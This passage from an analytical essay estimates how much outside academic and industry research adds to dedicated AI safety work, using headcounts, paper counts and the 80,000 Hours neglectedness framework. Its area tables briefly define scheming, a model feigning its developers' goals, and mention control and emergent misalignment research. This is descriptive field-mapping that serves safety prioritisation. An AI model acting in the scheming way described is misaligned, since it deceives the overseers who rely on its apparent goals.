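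Shlegeris also argued that Leech's own list of examples weakened the argument. The list contained nine academic contributions from two decades, yet Leech had judged two pieces of dedicated work from a single annual review to be more significant. One was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own. The other proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services instead of one agent. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and that a more knowledgeable person would find many more. That is a fair defence of the number of contributions, but the dispute was about their value.

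Other commenters explained how a large, competent field could miss the core problems. One discussed formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. Researchers have adapted these methods to neural networks, but nobody has a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so the methods can't yet prove that a network has this property. The commenter thought that dedicated safety researchers should write the specification, and that formal methods would become useful only afterwards.

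Another commenter expected serendipity to work for fundamental questions, where an academic who is free to explore may happen to know the right things. The commenter expected it to work less well for engineering a particular advanced system, because only the people building the system would understand what it needed. As an example, the commenter wrote that the Wright brothers wouldn't have had much to say about making a modern jet safe.

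A third commenter doubted that most of the research areas Leech had listed would matter much for AGI. The commenter argued that, by Leech's reasoning, animal welfare would not be neglected either, because so many academics study animals. The comparison is a good warning against counting a whole discipline, but Leech's model discards 99.1% of academic AI work before applying the discount.

A commenter who signed as Vojta (presumably Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech thanks in the post) asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of the danger from advanced AI. Vojta could imagine a loss of only 10%, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. If this loss comes on top of Leech's discount, the 162 dedicated equivalents fall to 146 with a 10% loss and to 3 with a 98% loss.

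It may be wrong to apply both, though. The percentages CS and SL already exclude work that isn't relevant to the problem, and much of that work is irrelevant because nobody was trying to solve the problem. Leech used these overlaps to account for the difference between trying to solve a problem and helping by accident, but admitted that they might not do so adequately. Someone who chooses a low SL because academics have other aims, then adds a large discount for the same reason, counts the same weakness twice.

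Vojta found the 98% case hopeful. If research loses 98% of its potential value because it isn't aimed at safety, then persuading an academic to care about safety could multiply that person's contribution by up to 50.

### The missing companies

Leech left out commercial research because the estimate was meant only as a lower bound. Commercial research produced only about 10% as many papers as academic research. Dan Elton, who was helping to introduce AI models into hospital radiology clinics, objected that the estimate omitted a great deal of work. Elton's team had to build extra models to catch unusual images and to check that a scan showed the right part of the body, the right way up. Elton argued that every major company deploying machine learning had similar problems with robustness and a strong commercial reason to solve them.

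Leech agreed that industry mattered more than its papers indicated, and that gap has probably widened since 2020. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on the safety field's separation from academia, reports that companies now develop most of the important components of leading language models, and that OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the review process influenced which projects people were willing to start.

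But Elton also judged that more than 90% of research on explaining AI had no relevance to existential safety, citing the failed tests of saliency maps and other explanations. Applying Elton's comment to Leech's model would therefore raise the number of outside researchers but lower the weight on one of their largest areas. A radiology team that detects upside-down scans is working on a real safety problem, but one far from controlling advanced AI.

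### An estimate for 2026

Both fields have grown since Leech wrote. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research. No equally good figure exists for the rest of machine learning. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and about 48,500 in Germany. These add up to roughly 320,000.

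That figure overcounts by including inventors and presumably many people who do research only part of the time, but it also leaves out most of the world. According to ThePrint (2026), the data come from Zeki, a talent analytics firm. The ranking that reports the figure puts India ahead of China, which suggests that the data miss many Chinese researchers. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave 100,000 as a plausible number, which is a reasonable low value.

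S is now partly measurable. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI articles dealt with anything close to safety or security, less than half the 5% in the example above. Nobody has measured C, CS, SL or the discount. The three cases below use Leech's formula with these inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated technical researchers | 600 | 600 | 600 | Counted, with gaps |
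| Outside researchers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 320,000 | Partly counted |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | Guess |
| S | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% measured from articles, 5% a guess |
| CS | 5% | 5% | 5% | Guess |
| SL | 5% | 10% | 30% | Guess |
| Discount | 90% | 80% | 50% | Guess |
| **Outside work in direct equivalents** | **30** | **240** | **4,320** | |
| **Total effort ÷ direct effort** | **1.05** | **1.4** | **8.2** | |

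The middle case equals the ratio implied by Shlegeris's 70%, but this is weak confirmation, because slightly different round numbers would have given 1.2 or 1.8. The middle case also corresponds to a relevance weight of only 0.12%. Outside work is worth 144 times as much in the high case as in the low case. Most of that difference comes from guesses about SL and the discount, which together account for a factor of 30, so better headcounts would hardly narrow the range.

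The low and high cases are also less likely than they may look, since each requires several inputs to be wrong in the same direction. Combining a high SL with a heavy discount, or a low SL with a light one, gives a ratio closer to the middle case. For example, setting SL to 30% and the discount to 90% in the middle case gives a ratio of 1.6.

Counting papers gives a rough check. ICLR and ICML, two of the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 804 safety papers in 2026 with no known connection to a safety organisation or funder. These papers represent the work of between 480 and 3,300 full-time researchers. Leech's 80% discount reduces that to the equivalent of 96 to 660 dedicated researchers, for a ratio of 1.2 to 2.1. Without the discount, the ratio is 1.8 to 6.5. The papers are all about risks from advanced AI, so this estimate doesn't require guessing SL. But some of the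 researchers were consciously working on the problem, and the count leaves out NeurIPS, the third conference, as well as the rest of machine learning.

Counting accumulated work instead of current staff might raise the middle estimate of 1.4. If dedicated research has grown by 50% a year and outside research by 20%, the estimate rises to 1.8, or to 1.6 if 15% of old work goes out of date each year. If both have grown by about 20% a year, it stays at 1.4.

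The ratio depends as much on the number of dedicated researchers as on the number of outside ones. With 110 dedicated researchers in 2020, the illustrative version of Leech's model gave a ratio of 2.5. The middle case assumes more than twice as many outside researchers but gives a lower ratio, mainly because the number of dedicated researchers has grown more than fivefold. The argument that counts of safety researchers leave out most of the work was therefore stronger when Leech made it than it is now.

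The ratio is also an average across outside researchers, and an additional researcher may contribute less. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suggested that a well-developed field helps with every neighboring problem, but branches as it grows and spends a smaller share of its effort near any one of them. If so, doubling the number of people in machine learning would add less to safety than the existing researchers do, unless alignment became one of the field's main interests.

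### When a few results carry most of the value

All of these estimates treat researchers within each group as interchangeable. Leech knew that intellectual impact doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people, but used a headcount because it was relatively easy. A few research results often matter more than all the others combined, so a group's share of the people can be very different from its share of the progress.

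Suppose a field has produced 100 useful results, 24 by dedicated researchers and 76 by outsiders. Out of a total value of 100 points, five of the results are worth 14 points each, and the other 95 share the remaining 30 points equally. If dedicated researchers produced four of the best five, they contributed 62% of the value, and the ratio of total to direct effort is 1.6, compared with 4.2 if every result counts equally.

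The value-weighted estimate is fragile too. If the dedicated researchers had produced only three of the best five, their share would fall to 49% and the ratio would rise to 2.1. The choice to credit RLHF to OpenAI's safety researchers or to the academics before them could alone move the estimate this far. Shlegeris's 70% depends on choices like this, which he made informally and all at once.

Leech thought that any proxy for productivity on the real problem would be better than headcounts, and wished for an alignment version of an existing collection of AI insights. Its compilers would need to choose the important advances before looking up who made them. They would also need to include forum posts, since a list without them would favour outsiders. Limiting the list to self-described safety research would favour the dedicated field, so they would need to look at other work too.

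Several judges would then have to rate each advance. They should include people who disagree about how hard alignment is, because those people will also disagree about the value of methods like RLHF. A single average would hide this disagreement, so publishing a ratio for each view would be better. The judges should also come from both dedicated safety organisations and mainstream machine learning. Shlegeris works for a dedicated safety organisation, and Leech listed being a PhD student as a conflict of interest.

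The most useful question for the judges would be how much dedicated work each outside result saved. If five safety researchers would have needed six months to work out sparse coding themselves, the earlier research on it saved them 2.5 person-years, however many people had worked on it. Adding up these savings would give the outside contribution in person-years of direct effort, without guessing C, S, CS, SL or a discount.

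This works for methods that safety researchers could have invented. It doesn't work for the large language models they study, which would have taken them thousands of person-years to build. Counting all that work as a contribution to safety would be absurd, because much of the danger comes from the same models.

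## Does counting outside work make one more safety researcher less valuable?

If outside work raises the total effort on AI safety to 1.4 times the direct effort, as in the middle estimate for 2026, one more safety researcher should be worth about 30% less than a count of dedicated staff implies. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when it scores how neglected a problem is, but it argues that its framework needs no such correction. Its solvability score measures how much of the problem doubling direct effort would solve. If most of the useful work happens elsewhere, doubling the small direct effort achieves little, so a low solvability score offsets a neglectedness score that is too high.

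### Why the undercount can cancel out

Take the simplest case, in which outside work just adds to direct work. As before, D is direct effort, O is outside effort, s is the relevance weight, and progress is k ln(D + sO). A 1% increase in direct effort raises the total by less than 1%, because direct effort is only part of it. For small changes, the two factors are

solvability = kD/(D + sO)

neglectedness = 1/D

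and their product is

kD/(D + sO) × 1/D = k/(D + sO)

With 600 dedicated researchers and outside work equivalent to 1,000 more, solvability is 0.375k and a newcomer adds 1/600 to direct effort. Multiplying these gives the newcomer's true marginal value, k/1,600, which is the same result as counting all 1,600 together.

The number of dedicated researchers would also cancel if outside work did something more complicated than add to the total. *Against neglectedness* treats this cancellation as a flaw in the framework, pointing out that a number which appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator has no effect on the answer, so the number of dragons in Westeros would do just as well. The algebra is right, and it also means that 80,000 Hours can undercount researchers without changing the answer, as long as it uses the same headcount in both factors.

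The cancellation is only approximate because a doubling is a large change. Going from 600 to 1,200 dedicated researchers raises the total from 1,600 to 2,200, which is worth k ln(2,200/1,600), or 0.32k. Without outside work, a doubling would be worth 0.69k. Counting outside work thus reduces solvability to 46% of its value without that work, rather than the 37.5% needed for exact cancellation, which makes the final answer about 22% too high. This error can never exceed 44%, or 0.3 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, so it is too small to worry about.

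A much larger error comes from mixing the two ways of counting. On that scale, a problem gets 4 points for solvability if a doubling would solve 1% of it, and 6 points for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it. If a doubling of all effort would solve 1% of the problem in this example, the scores are:

| Effort counted | Solvability | Neglectedness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort for both factors | 4.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
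| Direct effort for both factors | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| All effort for solvability, direct effort for neglectedness | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

### Where the solvability score comes from

It is easy to end up in the bottom row by accident. The 80,000 Hours article itself defines solvability in two ways. In the introduction, it is the effect of doubling the "resources" devoted to the problem, which could include indirect effort. In the scoring section, it is the effect of doubling "direct effort", and only this second definition supports the argument.

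People who define solvability correctly may still estimate it from the wrong evidence. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score. For problems that need new techniques, it usually relies on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. One of its rules of thumb is to look for a good track record in a related area, such as medical research. But medicine's track record reflects the work of everyone who contributed, including people who were studying something else.

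Ageing shows how large this error can be. Suppose that dedicated research on ageing amounts to 1,000 person-years, that the rest of biomedical research contributes the equivalent of 9,000, and that doubling all the relevant research on a typical disease solves 10% of it. Doubling the dedicated research on ageing would then raise the total only from 10,000 to 11,000 person-years, and would solve about 1.4% of ageing. Someone who applied the figure for a typical disease to the dedicated research alone would expect it to solve 10%.

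The same thing happens when people use a general prior, for instance that a doubling of effort solves about the same share of most problems. The solvability score is then k regardless of how much outside work there is, and multiplying it by 1/D gives k/D. This is too high by the full factor of 1 + sO/D, which brings back the overstatement that 80,000 Hours expected to remove.

Robert Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by around 1%. His estimate already allows for outside work if he meant adding another hundred or so dedicated researchers, but not if he meant doubling everything that helps. Anyone surveying experts could avoid this ambiguity by asking what 600 more dedicated researchers would achieve, rather than what doubling the effort would achieve.

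80,000 Hours also accepts a weighted count of all effort (the top row of the table), provided that both factors use the same count. This requires an estimate of the relevance weight, which is hard to get. But an honest judgement of how much doubling direct effort would add also requires one, because the answer depends on what other people have already done.

### Substitutes and complements

80,000 Hours expects extra direct work to achieve less when there is a lot of indirect work, because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. But those groups also build instruments, collect data and train people, which can make direct work more productive. Whether outside work lowers the value of one more safety researcher depends on which effect is stronger.

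Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that may be either substitutes or complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it to combine researchers' labour with the computing power they need for experiments. For direct effort D and weighted outside effort X, it is

E = [aD^r + bX^r]^(1/r)

Here a and b are the importance of each input and add up to 1. The number r, which can't be greater than 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As r falls, an imbalance between the inputs lowers E more. With D = 600, X = 1,000 and equal importance, E is 800 when r is 1 and 750 when r is −1. If r were very negative, E would be about 600, because the scarcer input would limit the total.

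Now assume logarithmic returns again, so progress is k ln E. Taking the power 1/r outside the logarithm gives

progress = (k/r) ln(aD^r + bX^r)

The marginal value of direct effort is the slope of this with respect to D:

marginal value = kaD^(r − 1) / (aD^r + bX^r)

Dividing the top and bottom by aD^r gives a form that is easier to read:

marginal value = (k/D) × 1 / [1 + (b/a)(X/D)^r]

Outside effort X appears only in the last term. If r is positive, more outside work makes that term larger and one more safety researcher less valuable. If r is negative, it makes the term smaller and the researcher more valuable. As r approaches 0, the term approaches b/a whatever X is, so the effect of outside work on the researcher's value disappears.

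With 600 dedicated researchers and a = b = ½, doubling outside effort has these effects on the marginal value:

| Relationship | X = 1,000 | X = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | k/1,600 | k/2,600 |
| In between (r → 0) | k/1,200 | k/1,200 |
| Complements (r = −1) | k/960 | k/780 |
| Counting direct effort only | k/600 | k/600 |

Counting only direct effort gives too high a value in all three cases. Doubling outside work raises the overstatement from a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 if the inputs are perfect substitutes, but lowers it from 1.6 to 1.3 if they are complements. When complementary outside work is plentiful, dedicated researchers are the bottleneck, so counting them alone gives nearly the right value. That count is badly wrong if such work is scarce, as with X = 60 and r = −1, where the marginal value is k/6,600 because the researchers have almost no outside work to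 use.

If outside work complements safety research, the growth of the dedicated field also matters more. If the 600 researchers became 1,200 while outside effort stayed at 1,000, the value of one more researcher would fall by a factor of 1.4 with perfect substitutes and 2.75 with complements (r = −1). Someone who believes that outside work mostly makes safety researchers more productive should worry less about the size of mainstream machine learning and more about how many people are joining AI safety.

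A fixed relevance weight makes sense only if r = 1. If r = −1, one more unit of outside work contributes the same as 0.36 units of direct work when X = 1,000, but only 0.09 units when X = 2,000.

### Why a useful tool may leave the value unchanged

It seems obvious that a tool which helps safety researchers get more done should make the next one more valuable. Under logarithmic returns, this isn't necessarily so. If a new tool makes everyone 50% more productive, effective effort is 1.5D and progress is

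k ln(1.5D) = k ln 1.5 + k ln D

The marginal value of a researcher is still k/D because two effects cancel. A newcomer gets 50% more done, but the other 600 researchers do too, so they have used up more of the easy discoveries and each further unit of work is worth less.

A comment on *Against neglectedness* misses the second effect. It proposes measuring the effective resources devoted to a problem as

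funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

and suggests that more funding without more talent raises the value of an extra person. If funding quadruples, an extra person does add twice as much to effective resources. But total effective resources have doubled as well, so under logarithmic returns each unit is worth half as much, and the value of the extra person is the same as before.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that returns are logarithmic. If doubling effort cut marginal value by a factor of only 1.4, as in one of Cotton-Barratt's toy examples, the 50% productivity gain would make the next researcher about 22% more valuable. The dividing line would then move from r = 0 to r = ½, and more kinds of outside work would raise the value of direct work.

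The other assumption is that the tool improves all the effort in the stock, when it can only improve work done after it appears. Suppose safety researchers have already done 2,000 person-years of work, and 600 of them work for another year. Without the tool, the stock reaches 2,600 and the marginal value is k/2,600. With the tool, each new person-year counts as 1.5, so the stock reaches 2,900 and the marginal value is 1.5k/2,900, or about k/1,930, which is 34% higher. After ten years with the same staffing, the advantage would fall to 9%. A new tool is therefore a good reason to join the field soon after it appears, but the reason weakens over time.

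*When causes multiply*, a forum essay, works out how to divide a budget when the result depends on two inputs multiplied together. Spending on each input should be proportional to its output elasticity, the percentage by which the result rises when that input rises by 1%. With equal elasticities, a planner would spend equally on direct and outside effort. But nobody controls both budgets. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that a single community can rarely change either of two large causes by a large percentage, so diminishing returns to its own work usually matter more than multiplication. A charity that funds ten safety researchers has almost no effect on how many people work in mainstream machine learning, so it needs to know how existing outside work affects the value of those ten.

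### Which outside work replaces a safety researcher?

The same outside work can replace one safety researcher and help another. Consider someone who spends two days a week writing software to run tests and three days interpreting the results. A free testing program that cuts the software work to half a day leaves four and a half days for interpretation, 50% more than before. But a colleague whose whole job was to write such a program now has to find something else to do. Direct preference optimisation likewise made preference training easier for every safety team, and removed most of the reason for a safety researcher to develop a simpler method.

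A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* said that a well-developed field helps with neighbouring problems, and wanted a model that separates work on the wider field, such as general tools and good research practice, from work on the problem itself. They thought that work on the field alone was unlikely to solve a hard problem that few of its members study. On this view, outside work complements direct work on the core problems of alignment, since somebody still has to apply the tools to those problems.

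Another commenter pointed out that parts of AI safety can be substitutes or complements. Debate between AI systems and amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants, are both ways to supervise AI on questions that are too hard for people. If one works, it doesn't matter much that nobody developed the other. But a system probably needs to be both aligned and robust, so success with one can't make up for failure with the other. If mainstream researchers make AI systems robust, dedicated work on alignment becomes more valuable, because alignment is then the remaining obstacle to a safe system.

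Leech replied with a worse possibility. Reward engineering is the design of rewards that capture what people want, and inner alignment is the separate problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers rewarded. Leech thought it easy to imagine that a lot of progress on reward engineering without matching progress on inner alignment could hurt us, presumably because developers would build more capable systems without knowing what goals those systems had adopted. The formula can't describe this harm, because it never lets E fall when either input grows. In this scenario, dedicated work on inner alignment would be worth more than any row of the table implies.

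*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of how AI could speed up its own development, also assumes that research consists of complementary tasks, so doing more of one can't easily make up for neglecting another. This corresponds to a negative r. If safety research is similar, the outside field can finish every task it has reason to do, and the value of one more safety researcher will depend on the tasks that are left. But this is an argument by analogy from a model that assumes complementarity.

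The value of r probably differs between parts of AI safety. It is probably close to 1 where companies want the same result as safety researchers, such as a chatbot that follows instructions. It is probably negative where mainstream researchers produce what safety work needs but have no reason to complete that work themselves. A single value for the whole field would average very different kinds of work, so it would be a poor guide for a newcomer who can choose between them.

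### The ability to use other people's results

Outside work helps only if safety researchers can find, understand and adapt it. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. The term comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989), which argues that firms do research partly so they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can encourage research. If a firm has to do research to understand other people's results, it has more reason to do research when more of those results are available. The traditional view was that spillovers discourage research, because a firm that can copy its rivals has less reason to do its own.

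Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the idea to countries. In one simple model they describe, a country's productivity A grows each year by

n(g − 1)A + m(F − A)

Here n is the country's effort on new inventions, and g is the factor by which an invention multiplies productivity. F is productivity in the world's most advanced economy, and m is the country's effort on adapting foreign technology. If A is 100 and F is 150, raising m by 0.01 adds 0.5 to productivity. If F rises to 200, the same increase in m adds 1. This rise in F doubles the value of work on adapting foreign technology without changing the value of work on new inventions.

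In AI safety, this would mean that as mainstream machine learning advances, a researcher who can adapt its results becomes more valuable, while the value of one who starts from first principles doesn't change. The analogy overstates the benefit, though, because a poor country wants roughly what a rich one already has, while most of what mainstream machine learning has achieved doesn't help keep AI under control.

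Aghion and Jaravel add that when absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build that capacity. AI safety had this problem when its researchers reinvented probes, and more papers that nobody in the field had read would not have helped them.

The distance between fields also seems to matter. Audretsch, in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, reports that firms need substantial capabilities of their own to use knowledge from other industries, but far less capability to benefit from nearby firms in the same industry. A safety team can probably pick up a new training method from another language model team quickly, but to borrow from neuroscience or voting theory it needs someone who also knows that subject.

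This gives a newcomer from mainstream machine learning some extra value as a translator. How much depends on how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, which Leech thought might be a crux in the disagreement with Shlegeris. Leech had tacitly assumed medium to high transfer. Leech also hoped that senior academics could ease AI safety's shortage of people to train juniors. Shlegeris doubted this because most people doing safety research at universities seemed to have advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment.

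Some statistical evidence suggests that outside research raises the value of a firm's own. *Attribution and other problems in assessing the returns to agricultural R&D* (Alston and Pardey, 2001) describes Adam Jaffe's finding that, on average, firms earned higher returns on their own research when it was in areas where other firms did a lot of research. We would expect this if outside research and a firm's own were complements, but a boom that the firms share could produce the same pattern.

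The usual regression can't show whether outside work makes one more safety researcher less valuable, because it multiplies a firm's own research by the research of others, which fixes r at 0 regardless of the data. *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) criticizes treating other firms' activity as one more input, because this implausibly implies that a firm could use it in place of its own inputs. To learn whether outside work replaces safety researchers, economists would need an equation in which r can vary.

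### Does it change which cause comes first?

In a reply to *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that most problem areas receive indirect help. If outside work raises total effort to 1.4 times direct effort in every cause, counting only direct effort makes each one look 1.4 times as neglected as it is, but their ranking stays the same. Counting outside work should lower AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more outside help, relative to direct effort, than other causes do.

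Todd expected the effect to be largest for causes that appear very small, since a given amount of outside work makes more difference to a small field. AI safety has 600 dedicated researchers. If an equally important and tractable cause had 60,000, one more person would be worth 100 times as much in AI safety, counting only direct effort. If AI safety's outside work is also counted and the other cause gets none, the advantage falls to 71 times in the middle estimate for 2026 and 12 times in the high one. Todd thought outside work probably did make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research, which is also tiny. He concluded that extremely neglected causes are generally less good than they first appear.

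Todd's reply works if people score every cause the same way, but they often don't. 80,000 Hours notes that it can estimate solvability for global health from the cost-effectiveness of existing programmes against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. Those results already reflect all the outside help the programmes received. AI safety has no comparable record, so its score is more likely to rest on a general prior that ignores outside work. The overstatement would then apply to AI safety but not malaria, even if both received the same share of indirect help.

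Leech agreed that a uniform effect would leave the ranking unchanged, but said the absolute level is still very important. It affects how soon people might solve the problem, and whether someone else would do a particular piece of work if you didn't. Leech also thought that safety researchers needed a model of how their field works, and that a big part of that model was whether thousands of smart people were about to join. If they were, writing a textbook or a clear statement of the problem this year could be better than doing an experiment that one of the newcomers would do anyway.

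The absolute size of the reduction in risk also matters to anyone with a fixed standard. If each doubling of the total effort reduces the risk by 1%, as Wiblin guesses, one more researcher reduces it by 0.0024% when the total is equivalent to 600 researchers and by 0.0009% when it is equivalent to 1,600. A funder who requires a reduction of at least 0.001% for the cost of one researcher would fund the job only in the first case.

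### Estimating returns from past progress

Those percentages depend on k as well as on the size of the effort, and Wiblin's figure for k was a guess. A better estimate would be based on how much progress earlier increases in effort brought. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes one that divides the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of its inputs. It says that deciding what to count as inputs and outputs is important. For AI safety, omitting outside work from the inputs would bias the estimate, in a direction that depends on whether outside work grew faster or slower than the work that was counted.

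Suppose direct effort doubled from 300 to 600 while outside effort rose from 500 to the equivalent of 1,000. Total effort also doubled, from 800 to 1,600, so progress was k ln 2. Someone who counted only direct effort would also see a doubling and would estimate k correctly. But if outside effort had started at 250, total effort would have risen from 550 to 1,600, and progress would have been 1.07k. The same person would attribute all of that progress to one doubling of direct effort and estimate k at 1.5 times its true value.

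The table assumes perfect substitutes, with outside effort ending at 1,000 in every row. The true marginal value at the end is always k/1,600:

| Outside effort at the start | Estimated k ÷ true k | Apparent marginal value | Apparent ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no growth) | 0.30 | k/2,000 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 0.54 | k/1,110 | 1.4 |
| 500 (doubled) | 1.00 | k/600 | 2.7 |
| 250 (quadrupled) | 1.54 | k/390 | 4.1 |

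In the top row, the 80,000 Hours argument works again and requires no judgement. Outside effort was constant, so the record shows what a doubling of direct effort achieved by itself. The estimate of k is too low by about as much as the headcount is, and the final value is nearly right, though slightly too low because direct effort was a smaller part of the total at the start. If outside effort grew quickly, some of the progress credited to direct effort came from other people's work, and the two errors compound.

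The second row is probably closest for AI safety, because dedicated research seems to have grown faster than mainstream machine learning. Estimated returns would then look disappointing, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the problem had become much harder. But only outside work that helps with safety is relevant here, and it could have grown much faster than the field as a whole. The number of safety papers with no known connection to a safety organisation rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026.

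Agricultural economists have made the same mistake for decades. In the 292 studies that Alston and Pardey drew on, the estimated return on agricultural research alone averaged 99.6% a year. To test whether such returns were believable, they took a lower figure, 48%, the average for studies of American agriculture as a whole. If the $1.21 billion that the United States spent on public agricultural research in 1980 had earned 48% a year, it would have been worth about $3,000 billion by 2000, which is more than 20 years of the country's entire agricultural output.

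They concluded that the estimates were probably too high on the whole, partly because the studies omitted relevant research. Private companies tend to spend more on agricultural research when governments do, so a study that includes only public spending attributes some of the companies' results to public research. Their own work on American states found very large spillovers from one state to another. A study that ignores these spillovers overstates how much of a state's progress came from its own research. It also understates the total return on that research, because it leaves out the benefits to everyone else.

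A study of AI safety would also have to allow for benefits in that direction. Companies with no particular interest in safety adopted RLHF after safety researchers had made it work on language models. If the companies' later improvements to RLHF then helped safety teams, some of the outside effort in the formula exists only because of earlier direct effort. Counting that outside effort as independent would then understate the original researchers' value.

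## Which safety problems get little help from outside, and is that changing?

A newcomer to AI safety has to choose some particular part of it, and outsiders help with some parts far more than others. Two counts of conference papers show how uneven the attention is. The 2026 conference classification put each of its 2,328 safety papers into one of 17 areas. Silva did much the same with 2,182 papers, using 19 areas and a partly overlapping set of conferences:

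| Area | 2026 classification | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
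| Model organisms (models deliberately made misaligned for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |

The top four areas account for 73% of the papers in the classification and 78% of Silva's, while scheming, control, biorisk and dangerous-capability evaluations together account for only 4.3% and 1.3%. Scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, is one of the main reasons people worry about losing control of AI.

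Outsiders must have written much of the work in the large areas. Only about 600 of the classification's papers have a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. Even if all 600 were about interpretability or alignment training, more than 500 papers in those two areas would have no such connection.

The small numbers are less reliable than the large ones. Silva puts 91 papers in a separate category for general tests of harm and trustworthiness, which may explain why so few count as dangerous-capability evaluations. Both counts also list each paper under only one main area, so a paper that uses probes to detect when a model is lying may appear under interpretability.

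Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on scheming and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing, while there is still almost none on control or model organisms.

### Work that never reaches a conference

People in the smallest areas often publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for scheming, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

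That review also covers forum posts and preprints, so it offers a check on the conference counts. It lists 22 pieces of work on control from one year, whereas the three conferences accepted nine in eight years. It also lists 17 on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Much of this research involves building misaligned models on purpose, yet the classification has only five papers under model organisms.

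The gap is also smaller in staff numbers. Arb Research estimates that 150 to 300 FTEs work on two interpretability topics, reverse engineering and sparse coding, and 60 to 140 work on tests for deception and scheming. That ratio is about two to one, compared with 19 to one for papers. Adding the review's other interpretability topics would raise it, but reaching 19 to one would require about 1,900 interpretability researchers, three times the technical staff on the 2025 headcount list.

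These estimates are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each topic, used only public information, and may count the same person under several topics. A review organised by topic also gives small topics more space than a random sample would.

Some areas still have very few people working on them. Corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, has two entries, each with an estimated 1 to 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs). "Iterative alignment", which means training models to give better outputs, has more than 500 FTEs, and most of the AI industry funds it.

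### Critch's ranking

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch made an early attempt to judge research areas separately. Critch scored ten of them for how much they would help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and for how neglected they were. All the scores are out of 10, and Critch called them entirely subjective:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
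|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new situations | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
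| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch based many of the forecasts on incentives. He expected companies to pay for robustness because they can't sell unreliable products. Advertisers had always wanted to know what people prefer. He expected interpretability to become popular because companies would need it to develop products faster. Agent foundations had no such backers, and Critch thought that about half of the world's progress on it came from one small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

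Multiplying Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect gives a crude measure of priority. Interpretability scores 48 for 2020, second only to accountability at 56. By 2030 it falls to 16, behind accountability, social choice, agent foundations and human–robot interaction. By this measure, interpretability was an excellent choice in 2020 but would be a mediocre one in 2030.

With four years to go, the forecasts we can check look accurate so far. Interpretability is now the largest area in both paper counts, and companies employ hundreds of people to train models on human preferences. Agent foundations still accounts for less than 2% of safety papers. Silva counted ethics papers separately and found 1,778 on fairness and discrimination but only 194 on accountability and transparency. Critch also doubted that multi-agent research would become much more concerned with society as it grew, and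 the classification has only 45 papers on multi-agent safety.

This record is limited evidence of foresight, because Critch expected neglect to fall in all ten areas, so growth in any of them would have fitted the forecast. The best evidence is interpretability, where Critch predicted one of the two steepest falls in neglect. The ranking also left out scheming, control and model organisms, because Critch considered only areas where groups were already publishing results, and a neglected problem can't appear on such a list until somebody has started a field to study it.

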